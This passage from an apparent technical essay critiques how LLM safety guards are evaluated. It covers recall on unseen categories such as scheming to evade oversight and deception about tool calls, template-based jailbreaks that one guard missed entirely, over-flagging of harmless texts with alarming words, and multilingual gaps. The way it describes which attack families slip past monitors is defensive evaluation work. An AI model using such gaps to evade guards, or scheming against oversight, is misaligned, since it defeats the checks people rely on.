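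At a false positive rate of 1% on familiar harmless conversations, a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of familiar harmful conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds, its recall ranged from 82.7% for replies that try to control the user to 0.0% for insecure code. The published average recall of 38.8% includes the familiar test set, and without it the average is 31.3%. Some of these failures reflect the labels as much as the guard, since nothing in its training data indicated that insecure code counts as unsafe.

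They then added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh, repeating this for each kind. A simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the benefit of variety, because some of the kinds are similar (two involve deception about tool calls, for instance). So they compared the guard trained on all six with a group of six guards, each trained on one of the extra kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any guard in the group flagged it. If variety itself helps, the single guard should do better than the group.

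It did much better on hidden tool use and on scheming (replies that plan to evade oversight), but about the same on most of the other kinds. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benefit of varied data is "not robust", but their test is somewhat too strict. Each of the six guards has its own threshold with an FPR of 1%, so together they may flag up to 6% of harmless conversations. A single guard that matches the group's recall at an FPR of 1% is therefore better than the group. The experiment supports testing on kinds of harm left out of the training data, however varied that data is, but it's weaker evidence that variety doesn't help.

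*Reflex-Guard* shows that results can vary sharply between unfamiliar attacks. Its best classifier had a recall of 95.9% on the main test set. At the same threshold, it caught every prompt from two further families of attack, one that adds meaningless characters and one that encodes the request. It caught none of the 60 prompts from a third family, which hides requests inside harmless-looking templates, and an average over the three families would obscure that difference.

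All the harmless prompts in training and in the main test set come from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and all the harmful ones come from elsewhere. A classifier could therefore do very well by recognising AlpacaEval's style, without detecting harm. The harmful test prompts come from different datasets than the harmful training prompts, but that doesn't prevent this shortcut. The three attack families also have no harmless counterparts, so a filter that blocked all encoded text, including harmless text, would have caught every encoded attack too.

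*Reflex-Guard* reports that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 catches the whole third family without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. That can't be right, because the FPR of roughly 5% worked out earlier means about 100 false alarms at 0.25, and lowering the threshold can't reduce that number. Most of the third family's reported scores are also between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them.

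### Harmless texts with alarming words

Higher recall on new attacks is of little use if the classifier achieves it by reacting to words like "kill" and "bomb". Fine-tuning can teach this habit when alarming words appear almost only in the harmful training examples. If the words are independent of each other, a word's contribution to the log-odds of harm is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

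Suppose "kill" appears in 4% of the harmful training texts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The word alone then multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by 40. If the team adds enough harmless questions about killing weeds and computer processes that the word appears in 2% of the harmless texts, it only doubles the odds. A language model also uses a word's context, but fine-tuning does little to reinforce this if the word alone predicts the label.

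One of Karne's plain fine-tunes of Qwen3Guard raised its false positive rate on XSTest from 0.4% to 13.7%, with thresholds set to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat.

The FPR for all traffic can easily hide a change like this. Suppose 1 in 50 harmless messages contains alarming words, and the FPR on those messages rises from 1% to 15%. The overall FPR rises by only 0.28 percentage points. The extra false alarms would mainly affect people who use those words at work, such as nurses, security staff and crime writers.

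Karne's comparison is a good model for this check because it keeps the thresholds that were right for ordinary traffic. An evaluator can make the test stricter by pairing each harmless text that contains alarming words with a harmful text that uses the same words, such as a question about killing a mosquito with one about killing a neighbour. The share of pairs in which the harmful text scores higher shows whether the model can tell the two uses apart, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

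The classifier also needs testing on plain harmless texts from new sources, because it may flag anything that looks unlike its harmless training data. Fomin ran two small text classifiers that their developers had fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. One of them, from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of blunt harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts, so it would look excellent in a comparison of recall alone.

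### A minimum evaluation set

A before-and-after comparison that claims more than a gain on one dataset needs at least these tests:

| Test | Texts | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Held-out texts from every source used in fine-tuning | Recall at the matched FPR, and AUC |
| Omitted sources | Each source in turn, scored by a model that did not train on it | Gain over the original model, source by source |
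| Original benchmarks | Tasks and formats that the original model already handled | Losses, against a tolerance set in advance |
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of real messages, plus harmless texts with alarming words | FPR, separately for the two groups |
| Categories and languages | Harmful and harmless texts for each one | Recall and FPR for each one |

Each model's threshold should be the same in all five tests, because the team will deploy only one threshold per model. Setting a new threshold for each benchmark would hide the shifts in scores that cause problems in deployment. If the team instead plans to use separate thresholds, such as one for prompts and one for responses, the tests should use those.

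Comparing the two models on a single category takes more texts than teams usually have. If the models disagree on 20% of the harmful texts in a category, the standard error of the difference in recall is 6.3 points with 50 texts and 3.2 points with 200. With 50 texts, even a true loss of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. It makes sense to choose the few categories where a loss would be unacceptable, such as self-harm, and collect most of the extra texts for those.

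The test needs both harmful and harmless texts in each language. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and their guard flagged none of them. They had no harmful Swahili conversations, and a guard that can't process Swahili might also flag nothing, so this result doesn't show that the guard works in Swahili. They then added a detector that raises the score of any conversation whose activations are far from those in the training data. It raised average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour from 31% to 38%, but the combined system flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut that rate to 7.6%.

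An overall figure can hide a serious loss in a language that makes up a small share of the test set. Suppose a test set has 900 harmful messages in English and 100 in Bengali. Fine-tuning raises recall from 70% to 80% in English and lowers it from 60% to 30% in Bengali. Overall recall rises from 69% to 75%, although the classifier now misses 70 of the 100 Bengali messages instead of 40.
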